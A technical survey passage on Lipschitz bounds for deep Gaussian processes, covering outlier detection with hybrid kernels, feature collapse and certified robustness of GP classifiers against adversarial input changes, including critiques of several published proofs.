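Liu and colleagues use this construction in SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which puts a GP on top of a residual neural network. Spectral normalisation rescales each weight matrix to keep its largest singular value, which is its Lipschitz constant, below a chosen limit. If a correction contains two matrices limited to 0.7, with an activation function of Lipschitz constant 1 between them, its L is at most 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

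For a GP layer with an identity mean function, the norm bound can likewise guarantee that the layer's mean keeps different inputs apart. Suppose σ = ℓ = 1, the inducing points are at 0 and 1, and the inducing values differ from the identity by 0.2 and −0.2. The correction to the identity then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.45, so the layer's mean multiplies every distance by a factor between 0.55 and 1.45. This guarantee applies only to the mean, and noise added by the sampler can still make two inputs hard to tell apart.

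The construction needs input and output to have the same dimension. A linear map from 784 pixels to 5 hidden values erases every change in a subspace of at least 779 dimensions, and no continuous map to fewer dimensions can be one-to-one. In the DistGP network for brain scans, each hidden GP turns twelve means and twelve standard deviations into two means and two standard deviations. That step can't have a lower bound over all its possible inputs, whatever its upper bound.

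Salimbeni and Deisenroth use principal component projections as mean functions when a layer reduces the dimension, and these projections can also map different inputs to the same point. Popescu and colleagues trained DGPs with such mean functions on the "banana" toy data set. Distributional uncertainty stayed low far from the data, because the projection had removed the differences perpendicular to the principal components it kept.

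### How a deep Gaussian process loses an outlier

Stacked GPs can also fail to detect an outlier even when no layer reduces the dimension. Popescu and colleagues trained a zero-mean DGP with two hidden layers on a one-dimensional regression task and tracked an input at −7.5, far from the training data. The first layer correctly gave it a high distributional variance. But the hidden value sampled from that layer fell close to the next layer's inducing points, so its distributional variance there was almost zero.

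The loss happens because the first layer returns its prior, a Gaussian centred at 0, for inputs far from the data, and training had also mapped the inliers to hidden values around 0. These values lay between −2.5 and 2.5 in the 2020 paper and between −2.0 and 1.0 in the 2022 paper. If the first layer's prior has a standard deviation of 1, 98.8% of the outlier's samples fall in the first range and 82% in the second. Once the sampler has drawn a hidden value of 0.4, for example, the next layer receives only that number, not the width of the distribution it came from.

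None of this violates an upper Lipschitz bound. In the toy experiments, the distributional variance in the hidden layers collapsed further as the number of inducing points grew.

The outlier's total variance can still be high, because its samples reach many parts of the second layer's mean function. Writing μ₂ and v₂ for that layer's mean and variance, and μ₁ and v₁ for the mean and variance of the hidden value, Popescu and colleagues approximate the total variance for many inducing points by

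v₂(μ₁) + v₁ (μ₂′(μ₁))²

They assume that v₂ is about the same for the outlier and an inlier. The outlier then has the higher total variance if

μ₂′(M)² / μ₂′(0)² ≤ σ²/V

where M and V are the mean and variance of the inlier's hidden value, and σ² is the first layer's prior variance. With σ² = 1 and V = 0.01, the second layer's mean can be up to ten times as steep at M as at 0.

This condition uses the slope at a single point, so it can be misleading when the outlier's samples are widely spread. The mean of the one-point layer, 2 exp(−x²/2), has zero slope at 0, so the approximation attributes no variance to the spread of the outlier's samples. But if the hidden value is standard normal, this mean has a variance of 0.31, compared with only about 0.015 for an inlier with M = 1 and V = 0.01.

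An outlier is easier to recognise if the second layer's inducing points form two groups with a gap around 0, as can happen in binary classification. Popescu and colleagues study two inducing points at −c and c. They claim that if ℓ² ≥ 2c², the outlier's average distributional variance is at least as high as the variance at the midpoint. This can't be right when most samples fall between the two points, because the variance there is highest at the midpoint and falls to zero at each inducing point. For c = 3σ₁, where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the outlier's samples, and ℓ² = 2c², the variance is 0.113σ² at the midpoint and averages 0.090σ² over the samples. The derivative in their proof omits the term that couples the two inducing points.

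A short lengthscale preserves the outlier much better. With ℓ = σ₁ and the same inducing points, the average is 0.94σ². But this lengthscale is 4.2 times shorter, so the factor σ/ℓ in the upper bounds is 4.2 times larger.

### The hybrid kernel

To keep the information that sampling discards, Popescu and colleagues pass on both the sampled value h and the Gaussian P from which it came. Their hybrid kernel multiplies a kernel on the samples by a kernel on the distributions. With one lengthscale for both parts, it is

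σ² exp(−‖h − h′‖²/(2ℓ²)) exp(−W2(P, P′)²/(2ℓ²))

As in a DistGP layer, the inducing points are Gaussians.

Suppose σ = ℓ = 1, S = 0, and the only inducing distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. An outlier has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but its sample matches the inducing sample exactly. An ordinary kernel gives the outlier a predictive variance of 0. Under the hybrid kernel, the W2 distance of 0.9 lowers the correlation to 0.67 and raises the variance to 0.56. An inlier with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 still has a variance of 0 if its sample also matches.

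The factor for the samples is necessary. In a zero-mean prior, the first layer gives every input the same Gaussian, so every W2 distance is zero. A kernel that used only these distances would make all function values in the next layer perfectly correlated, so every function drawn from the prior would be constant. DistGP networks, which don't sample hidden values, avoid this problem by using principal component mean functions, which give different inputs different Gaussians.

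The paper shows that the outlier's variance in the second layer exceeds the inlier's if the outlier's hidden variance is much larger than the variance of the inducing distributions and the inlier's hidden variance is about equal to it. The proof uses a single inducing distribution halfway between the two hidden means. In that case, it is enough for the inducing distribution's standard deviation to be closer to the inlier's hidden standard deviation than to the outlier's. For example, if the inlier's is 0.1 and the outlier's is 1, any value below 0.55 works.

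Popescu and colleagues expect training to satisfy their conditions because inducing points move towards the inliers. That is plausible, but the training objective doesn't enforce it. The conditions also don't specify how large the difference must be. In the example, raising the lengthscale from 1 to 10 reduces the outlier's variance from 0.56 to 0.008.

They compared the two kernels in convolutional DGPs trained on MNIST digits, using images of letters in many fonts (NotMNIST) as outliers. The score is the probability that a random outlier gets higher distributional uncertainty than a random MNIST test image, so guessing would give 0.5.

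| Hidden layers | Ordinary, 50 inducing points | Ordinary, 100 | Hybrid, 50 | Hybrid, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The hybrid kernel does much better in every row. The evidence that more inducing points harm ordinary DGPs is less consistent. Doubling the number of inducing points lowered the three-layer ordinary model's score from 0.97 to 0.89 on photographs of house numbers and from 0.94 to 0.84 on images of clothing. On NotMNIST its score rose slightly, while the hybrid model's scores fell in both deeper networks.

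### Conditions for feature collapse

The 2020 paper also gives a condition for feature collapse in ordinary DGPs. Let h and h′ be the hidden values of two inputs, and u the inducing values of a layer. Popescu and colleagues claim that the outputs for the two inputs converge as depth grows if the distributional variance is almost zero and every layer satisfies

(σ⁴/(4ℓ⁴)) ‖K⁻¹u‖² (h − h′)² < 1

A layer with two inducing points is a counterexample. It has σ = ℓ = 1 and noise-free inducing points at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a value equal to its location. The layer returns both inputs unchanged with zero variance, so they stay 1 apart however many such layers are stacked. Yet the left side of the inequality is 0.81. The proof fails because it assumes that one of the two hidden values coincides with every inducing point. The proof of the later DistGP bound makes a similar assumption.

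Even if a collapse condition is correct, a stack that violates it may still collapse for another reason. In the priors discussed earlier, for example, outputs converged in a stack that failed the condition of Dunlop and colleagues. Popescu and colleagues nevertheless use their inequality as design advice to avoid collapse, recommending a larger kernel variance, larger weights K⁻¹u or a longer lengthscale. For fixed weights, a longer lengthscale makes the left side of the inequality smaller, so the last recommendation contradicts their condition.

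Their 2022 condition for DistGP networks concerns the weights in front of the GPs. With D for a layer's width and W̃ for its normalised weights, Popescu and colleagues state that the network collapses if

D²⟨W̃, W̃⟩ ≤ 1 at every layer

D⟨W̃, W̃⟩ + σ²/(2l²) ≤ 1 at the last layer

The remark after the proposition gives different width factors. Only the last layer's kernel parameters appear. In this prior, all inputs have the same variance at a given hidden layer, so the hidden layers pass on differences between inputs only through their linear mean functions.

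They conclude that wide layers, large weights and a large last-layer kernel variance make collapse less likely. The researchers introduced the Lipschitz constraint on the filters to preserve distances, but it requires small weights, which bring the network closer to the collapse condition.

### When hidden layers lose their randomness

Hidden layers can also collapse in another sense, by becoming almost deterministic. Each input then has practically only one hidden value, though different inputs may still have different values. *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes* (Ustyuzhaninov, Kazlauskaite and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to factorised inference, the standard approximation that treats the inducing values of different layers as independent.

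Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues give an example with three layers, each of which computes either x or −x. If the data require the whole stack to return x, four of the eight combinations fit, those in which zero or two layers compute −x. The exact posterior can keep all four by making each layer's sign depend on the others. A posterior that treats the layers as independent can't represent this dependence, so it must fix each layer's sign. They call the lost uncertainty compositional uncertainty.

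The same happens in DGPs because randomness in one layer usually increases the variance of the next. When the data contain no noise, the final variance at the training inputs must be close to zero, so the earlier layers must lose their randomness too. Exceptions occur when the inducing points lie far from the hidden values.

In a two-layer test on noiseless data between −1 and 1, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues compared factorised inference with a method that lets the layers depend on each other. This method uses the hidden values at one layer's inducing points as the inducing inputs of the next. At x = 0, the first layer's standard deviation was about 0.001 with factorised inference and 0.05 with dependent layers, and the second layer's was 0.01 and 0.22. The training objective, a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, was 13.4 with factorised inference and 36.3 with dependent layers,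 so the dependent layers also gave a better approximation.

With noisy data, factorised layers may keep some variance, but that variance can be observation noise spread across the stack. An outlier keeps its high variance in the first layer because the variance collapses only in the range of the training data. Inliers have almost no hidden variance, and the hybrid kernel uses this difference, which an ordinary DGP discards. Near the data, the nearly deterministic hidden layers act like the neural network in SNGP, so they need a lower bound for the same reason.

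### How small the upper constant should be

Lowering L does not by itself destroy information. If a layer multiplies every distance by 0.1, a GP after it can recover the original distinctions with a lengthscale ten times shorter. The shorter lengthscale also multiplies that GP's factor σ/ℓ by 10, which cancels the gain in robustness. Popescu and colleagues constrain the filters but leave the GPs' lengthscales free, so training can undo the constraint. A layer does lasting damage when it shrinks some differences much more than others, which happens when L/a is large.

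Experiments on the constraint itself are small and have mixed results. Popescu and colleagues trained a non-convolutional DistGP network on a toy classification task, with and without constraining its linear maps to a Lipschitz constant of 1. With two hidden layers of five dimensions, the constraint slightly smoothed the predicted mean, and the distributional variance followed the data better. In a test with 50 units per layer, the constraint increased the correlation between hidden representations, which is a step towards feature collapse.

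Good outlier detection does not seem to require a constraint at every layer. On the NotMNIST test, the constrained network scored 0.82 with its distributional uncertainty and 0.92 with the entropy of its predictions. OVA-DM, which uses distances only in its last layer, scored 1.0 with its own uncertainty measure and 0.73 with entropy.

Setting both constants, a and L, to 1 would preserve every distance. This is ideal if all outliers are much farther from the data than any perturbation moves an input, but that may not be true of medical scans. In a block of 32×32×32 voxels, noise that changes every voxel by 0.05 moves the input by a Euclidean distance of 9.1, while a lesion that changes 100 voxels by 0.5 moves it by only 5. A network can respond more strongly to the lesion than to the noise only if L is more than 1.8 times a, so it has to distort input distances.

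## From a Lipschitz constant to a guarantee against small input changes

Turning a Lipschitz constant into a guarantee requires knowing how much the output can change before the prediction changes. With two classes, the prediction changes when the probability of the predicted class falls to 0.5. The certified radius is the size of input change within which this provably cannot happen.

Suppose a GP or DGP has one output f, and the probability p of the predicted class is Φ(f) averaged over the predictive distribution. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and its slope never exceeds 1/√(2π) = 0.399. Pair the draws of f at x with the draws of f′ at x′ as closely as possible. Then

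|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ 0.399 E|f − f′| ≤ 0.399 W2 ≤ 0.399 L ‖x − x′‖

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the output distribution. The prediction therefore keeps its class whenever

‖x − x′‖ < (p − 0.5) / (0.399 L)

For p = 0.9, the right side is almost exactly 1/L. The antisymmetric layer from earlier sections has L = 2.47, which gives a radius of 0.41. The formula for L does not contain the number of inputs, so a layer that takes a 784-pixel image can have the same constant. If each of the 784 pixels may change by up to δ, the whole change can have length up to 28δ, so the guarantee holds for δ up to about 0.015, or nearly four of the 255 steps between black and white.

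The Lipschitz constants of five such one-output layers have a product of about 91, which shrinks the certified radius to 0.011. Spread evenly over all pixels, this allows a change of 0.0004 per pixel, or a tenth of one grey level. The certificate also covers a change of one full grey level in at most seven pixels.

Sampling a DGP reduces the guaranteed radius further, because a program can only estimate p. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 lies far from its expected value. If 100 passes give an average of 0.9, then p is at least 0.71 with 99.9% confidence, which cuts the radius almost in half. With 10,000 passes, the lower limit rises to 0.88 and the radius shrinks by only about 5%.

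### How loose the radius is for one layer

With S = 0, the antisymmetric layer gives p = 0.9 at x = −0.26, and the class changes at x = 0.5, halfway between its two inducing points. The true distance from that input to the class change is 0.76, compared with the certified 0.41.

Part of the gap arises because the formula uses 0.399, the slope of Φ at zero, everywhere, although Φ is much flatter where a prediction is confident. Even at p = 1, the formula gives a radius of only 0.51.

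A single layer with two classes allows a better certificate. Its output is Gaussian, so the sign of the mean μ determines the class, and the radius is at least |μ| divided by the norm bound. At x = −0.26, the mean is 1.30 and the norm bound is 2.25, which gives a certified radius of 0.58. This method fails for a sampled DGP because its output is a mixture of Gaussians, which can have a positive mean and still give the first class a probability below 0.5.

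### Why the product of layers is looser

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants covers the case where every layer stretches the change as much as it can. This requires the change to reach each layer where that layer is steepest and to point in its steepest direction there.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can overestimate the constant of the whole network when the layers stretch different directions. For example, one linear layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has Lipschitz constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so their composition has constant 1.

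A stack of five copies of the antisymmetric layer, each passing only its mean to the next, shows how the overall slope depends on where each layer's input falls. For an input of x = 0.5, the hidden values are 0, 1, −1 and 1.20, and the last layer predicts its class with probability 0.89. Only the first layer is at its steepest point, so the slope of the whole stack at x = 0.5 is 4.5, far below 91.

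At x = 0.345, however, the stack's slope is 48, because each layer maps this input to itself and is close to its steepest there. A global constant must hold at every input, so it can't be below 48. The product is less than twice that, so most of the looseness at x = 0.5 comes from using a global constant.

Local Lipschitz constants make the bound much tighter. An input change of 0.06 moves the first hidden value by at most 0.13. The second layer's steepest slope over that interval limits how far the next hidden value can move, and the same step applies to each later layer. The final mean can move by at most 1.10, which is less than the 1.25 needed to change the class.

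| Method at x = 0.5, five layers | Radius |
|---|---|
| Product of global constants | 0.011 |
| Local slopes, layer by layer | 0.06 |
| True distance to the class change | 0.15 |

This works directly for layers that pass on a fixed value, such as DistGP layers. In a sampled DGP, the hidden value is Gaussian and can take any value, including one where the next layer is steepest. A local constant then holds only with some probability, and the certificate must treat the remaining probability as a probability of failure.

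### Bounding the range of predictions directly

A different approach computes the lowest and highest class probability anywhere in a region around the input, without using a Lipschitz constant. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, developed an algorithm that finds both to any chosen accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* extends it to regression, more kernels and sparse models. The region T is a box in which each input feature may vary by up to γ. If the lowest probability of the predicted class in T is above 0.5, T contains no adversarial example.

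The algorithm first bounds the mean, which is a weighted sum of kernel values. For the squared-exponential kernel, each value is σ² exp(−φ), where φ is half the squared distance to a training or inducing input, divided by ℓ². This curve is convex in φ, so a tangent lies below it and a chord lies above it. To bound the mean from below, the algorithm replaces each kernel value by the tangent if its weight is positive and by the chord if its weight is negative. What remains is a sum of one-dimensional parabolas, one for each input, and finding the minimum of a parabola over an interval is easy. (Proposition 2 of the 2021 paper, as printed, adds an upper bound on this sum where it needs a lower one.)

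The one-point layer has mean 2 exp(−x²/2), which has a true minimum of 0.65 when x ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The tangent gives a lower bound of 0.54, while the norm bound of 2, applied from the centre of the interval, gives only 0.21.

The variance is harder to bound. Standard software can find an upper bound by solving a convex quadratic problem. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so the algorithm instead computes a safe lower bound by solving 2N + 1 linear programs for N training points.

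With the probit Φ and two classes, these four numbers limit the class probability through the formula

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + v))

To find the lowest probability, the algorithm combines the lowest mean with the highest variance if that mean is positive, or with the lowest variance if it is negative. For example, a mean between 0.5 and 1.5 and a variance between 0.2 and 0.6 give probabilities between 0.65 and 0.91. The extreme mean and variance may occur at different inputs, so the true range can be narrower.

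To tighten the result, the algorithm uses branch and bound, which splits the box in two and repeats the calculation in each half. In the one-point layer, the half from 1 to 1.5 has a lower bound of 0.61, and the quarter from 1.25 to 1.5 has 0.64, close to the true minimum of 0.65. The algorithm always continues with the part that has the lowest bound, and evaluates the GP at inputs there to get an upper bound on the minimum. It stops when the upper and lower bounds differ by less than a tolerance ε. If it is stopped earlier, the bounds are still valid.

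The convergence proof of Blaas and colleagues assumes that the mean and the variance are Lipschitz in the box. Squared-exponential layers satisfy this assumption for any m and S, by the bounds from earlier sections. The proof requires only a finite Lipschitz constant, so a loose bound is enough.

With more than two classes, the algorithm divides the space of GP outputs into cells and bounds the probability of each cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of classes.

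### The price of an exact answer

In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change. Blaas and colleagues measured it on a laptop for a GP that distinguishes the digits 3 and 8 in 14×14-pixel images. They let one to ten pixels vary, set ε = 0.025, and averaged over 50 test images. For γ = 0.25, the average time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds once more than seven pixels could change. For γ = 0.125, it was only a few seconds with ten pixels.

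A Lipschitz certificate needs no search. Changing ten pixels by 0.125 each produces a change of length at most 0.40. For a layer with L = 2.47 and p = 0.9, the certified radius of 0.41 covers this change and every other change of that length, however many pixels it affects. Changing ten pixels by 0.25 each can produce a length of 0.79, which is outside the radius, so the certificate cannot show whether the layer is robust to it. Because the Lipschitz certificate takes less computation, it makes sense to try it first and to search only where it fails.

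### Gradient attacks that miss

The researchers tested GPs on a synthetic two-dimensional problem, on spam detection with 11 features, and on distinguishing the digits 3 and 8. The 2021 version adds photographs of shirts and T-shirts. The researchers trained each GP on 1,000 examples, and test accuracy was about 98% on the synthetic problem, 93% on spam, 98% on the digits and 90% on the photographs.

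They took one test point from each data set and enlarged the box until it contained an adversarial example. For comparison, they ran an earlier attack that follows the gradient of the GP's mean. Branch and bound found adversarial examples in all four cases, while the gradient attack found none for the synthetic point or the digit. In the 2020 version, the gradient attack still failed on the digit images when the selected pixels could take any value between black and white. For the shirt, it crossed the decision boundary but underestimated how far the probability could fall.

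At the synthetic point, the gradient leads away from the decision boundary, so the attack moves in the wrong direction however large the box is. Near the chosen email, the GP is almost linear, so the gradient gives the attack a good direction. A gradient-based robustness test can therefore make a GP appear robust when it is not. Four points are enough to show that this happens, but too few to estimate how often.

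### Better inference and greater robustness

The exact posterior of a GP classifier is not Gaussian, and the experiments compare two Gaussian approximations to it. The Laplace method matches the posterior's peak and its curvature there, and expectation propagation (EP) adjusts the mean and variance to fit the posterior as a whole. Blaas and colleagues measured how far each approximation is from a long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run, which they treat as the correct answer. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest class probability in a box with γ = 0.1 around each of 50 test points per data set. A smaller gap counts as greater robustness.

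| Data set | Laplace, distance to the reference | EP, distance to the reference | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.04 | 0.14 | EP about 5 times better |
| Spam | 0.35 | 0.32 | smallest difference |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 | EP about 5 times better |

The more accurate approximation was more robust every time, and the difference was smallest where the two were about equally accurate. Robustness also improved as the researchers increased the number of steps used to fit the kernel parameters from 10 to 40 and then 100. They contrast this with neural networks, where other researchers had found that more accurate models were less robust.

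This evidence is encouraging but limited. It compares two approximations on a handful of data sets, and the improvement does not track the difference in accuracy. EP is about five times better on both the synthetic data and the digits, although its advantage in accuracy is 0.90 in one case and 0.20 in the other. A small gap can also mean that a model is uncertain, even if a tiny input change would flip its predicted class. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 everywhere has a gap of zero.

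*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* also tested three sparse approximations (FIC, DTC and VAR) with 250 to 7,500 training images and 100 to 500 inducing points. More training images generally made FIC and VAR more robust, although VAR became numerically unstable beyond 2,500 images. DTC became slightly less robust on the digits and stayed about the same on the clothing. The number of inducing points had little effect. This fits the earlier result that adding an inducing point does not raise the norm bound if its value agrees with the existing mean.

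The same bounds can identify the most sensitive pixels. For each pixel, the researchers measured how much the probability range shifts when the pixel becomes lighter or darker. They then changed pixels in order of sensitivity in three-class images of digits and clothing, and compared the results with those from LIME, which explains a prediction with a local linear approximation. In some images, following LIME's order took more than three times as many pixel changes to cause a misclassification. For clothing, changing pixels at the border of the image was enough to cause one. Those pixels mean little to a human viewer, and a Lipschitz constant alone would not have identified them as sensitive.

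### Counting changed inputs

Some attackers can change only a few inputs but can change them by any amount, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. A guarantee within a Euclidean radius of 0.41 doesn't rule out such attacks, because turning one pixel from black to white is already a change of 1.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) bounds the number of inputs an attacker must change to turn a confident prediction into a confident prediction of the other class. A prediction is confident if the mean is below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of its values at the training points. Fixed probability thresholds such as 0.05 and 0.95 would be misleading, because strong regularisation can shrink a model's output until it never reaches them, which would make the model look perfectly robust.

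For each input coordinate, the method bounds how much the mean can rise when that coordinate changes and the others stay fixed. It divides the domain into slices and adds up the most that each kernel term could contribute along a path through them. The sum of the n largest bounds then limits how much the mean can rise when n coordinates change. Like a global Lipschitz constant, this guarantee holds for every starting point, including unseen test points.

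On a three-dimensional toy problem, the mean must rise by 3.97 to get from one threshold to the other. The method proves that changing two inputs raises it by at most 3.94, so all three must change. The largest rise in a million trial perturbations of two inputs was 3.49.

For the digits 0 and 1 at full resolution, with 1,000 training images and four inducing points, the guarantees were large:

| Lengthscale | Accuracy | Pixels an attacker must change |
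|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5% | 15 |
| 10 | 100% | 76 |
| 21.5 | 100% | 44 |
| 46.4 | 99% | 58 |

These two digits are unusually easy to separate. For 3 and 5, in 8×8-pixel images, the Gaussian-process model's guarantee was three pixels at a lengthscale of 2, with accuracy above 80%. Logistic regression had a guarantee of two pixels and an accuracy of about 70%. On spam data with 57 features, neither model had any guarantee, because the bounds could not exclude an attack through a single feature.

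Smith and colleagues also attacked one of their digit models. An existing gradient method often moved the image so far from the training data that the GP returned to its prior and never became confident in the wrong class. They changed the method to search along one pixel at a time, and among 470 confidently classified test images they found some for which changing five pixels was enough to make the model confident in the wrong class. The bound for this model is three pixels, so the true minimum is three, four or five, a narrower range than most certificates have.

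More inducing points weakened this guarantee. With two inducing points, the guarantee for the 3-versus-5 model was three changed pixels, and accuracy was 78%. With five, the guarantee fell to two pixels, while accuracy rose above 90%. This need not contradict the finding that inducing points hardly affect robustness, because the two experiments measure different things. Branch and bound comes within ε of the true range at particular test points, whereas the method of Smith and colleagues covers the whole domain and becomes looser with every added kernel term. As a second reason for the weaker guarantee, they note that terms closer together can make the mean itself steeper.

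### Uncertainty as a defence

Earlier studies by Grosse and colleagues in 2018, on GPs, and by Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani in 2017, on hybrids of GPs and deep networks, tested particular attacks but proved no guarantee. Smith and colleagues cite Grosse's findings that the GP's uncertainty can help to detect standard attacks and that both very long and very short lengthscales can protect against some of them. They saw the same pattern in their banknote data, with more robustness at the shortest lengthscale than at intermediate ones.

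A short lengthscale raises the factor σ/ℓ in the Lipschitz bound, but it can still help prevent confident errors. When the lengthscale is very short, the mean returns to zero between the data points, so an attacker who moves an input out of one class may land in a region where the model is not confident of any class. The steep mean still helps an attacker who only wants a different answer.

Smith and colleagues chose not to use the variance in their bound. They argue that it would add little because the mean is usually near zero where the model is uncertain. This holds for confidence thresholds with two classes but not with three, as the earlier softmax example showed.

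### Extending the search to deep models

All these methods apply to a single GP layer, exact or sparse, with a Gaussian approximate posterior. Smith and colleagues suggest that extending their bound to a deep GP may be straightforward, because hidden layers usually have few dimensions, but they leave this to future work.

Branch and bound would extend most easily to DistGP layers, because the ranges of means and standard deviations computed for one layer form a box that can serve as the input region for the next. A box ignores how the hidden values are related, so the first bounds would be loose, but splitting the original input box would tighten them.

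The treatment of several classes suggests an approach for a sampled DGP with two layers. One can divide the hidden space into cells. For each cell, one multiplies the lowest class probability that the second layer can give there by the lowest probability, over the input box, that the hidden value falls in the cell. The sum of these products over all cells is a valid lower bound on the DGP's class probability. This looks feasible with one or two hidden dimensions, but ten hidden dimensions with only ten intervals each would require 10¹⁰ cells. The Lipschitz product is loose, but computing it would still take a fraction of a second in that case.

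### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the prediction does not change for inputs within the certified radius, even if that prediction is wrong. The digit classifier with 98% accuracy misclassifies about one test image in fifty, and some of those images may have a large certified radius. A useful test report therefore gives the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius.

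The guarantee also covers only inputs inside its region. Shifting a white stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels high, sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels completely. The Euclidean length of this change is 6.3, about 15 times the radius of 0.41, yet a reader would hardly notice it. A certificate for shifts and rotations needs a region defined by those transformations, because a ball large enough to contain them would also contain many changes that turn the digit into a different one.

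Finally, every radius here belongs to the approximate posterior that the program uses. The exact posterior may give a different class, even at the original input. If the two output distributions were known to lie within a W2 distance η of each other throughout the region, the radius for the exact posterior would be at least

((p − 0.5)/0.399 − η) / L

With p = 0.9, L = 2.47 and η = 0.5, this is 0.20 instead of 0.41. For η above 1, no guarantee remains. In practice η is unknown. A long sampling run can estimate it at chosen inputs but can't bound it over a whole region.
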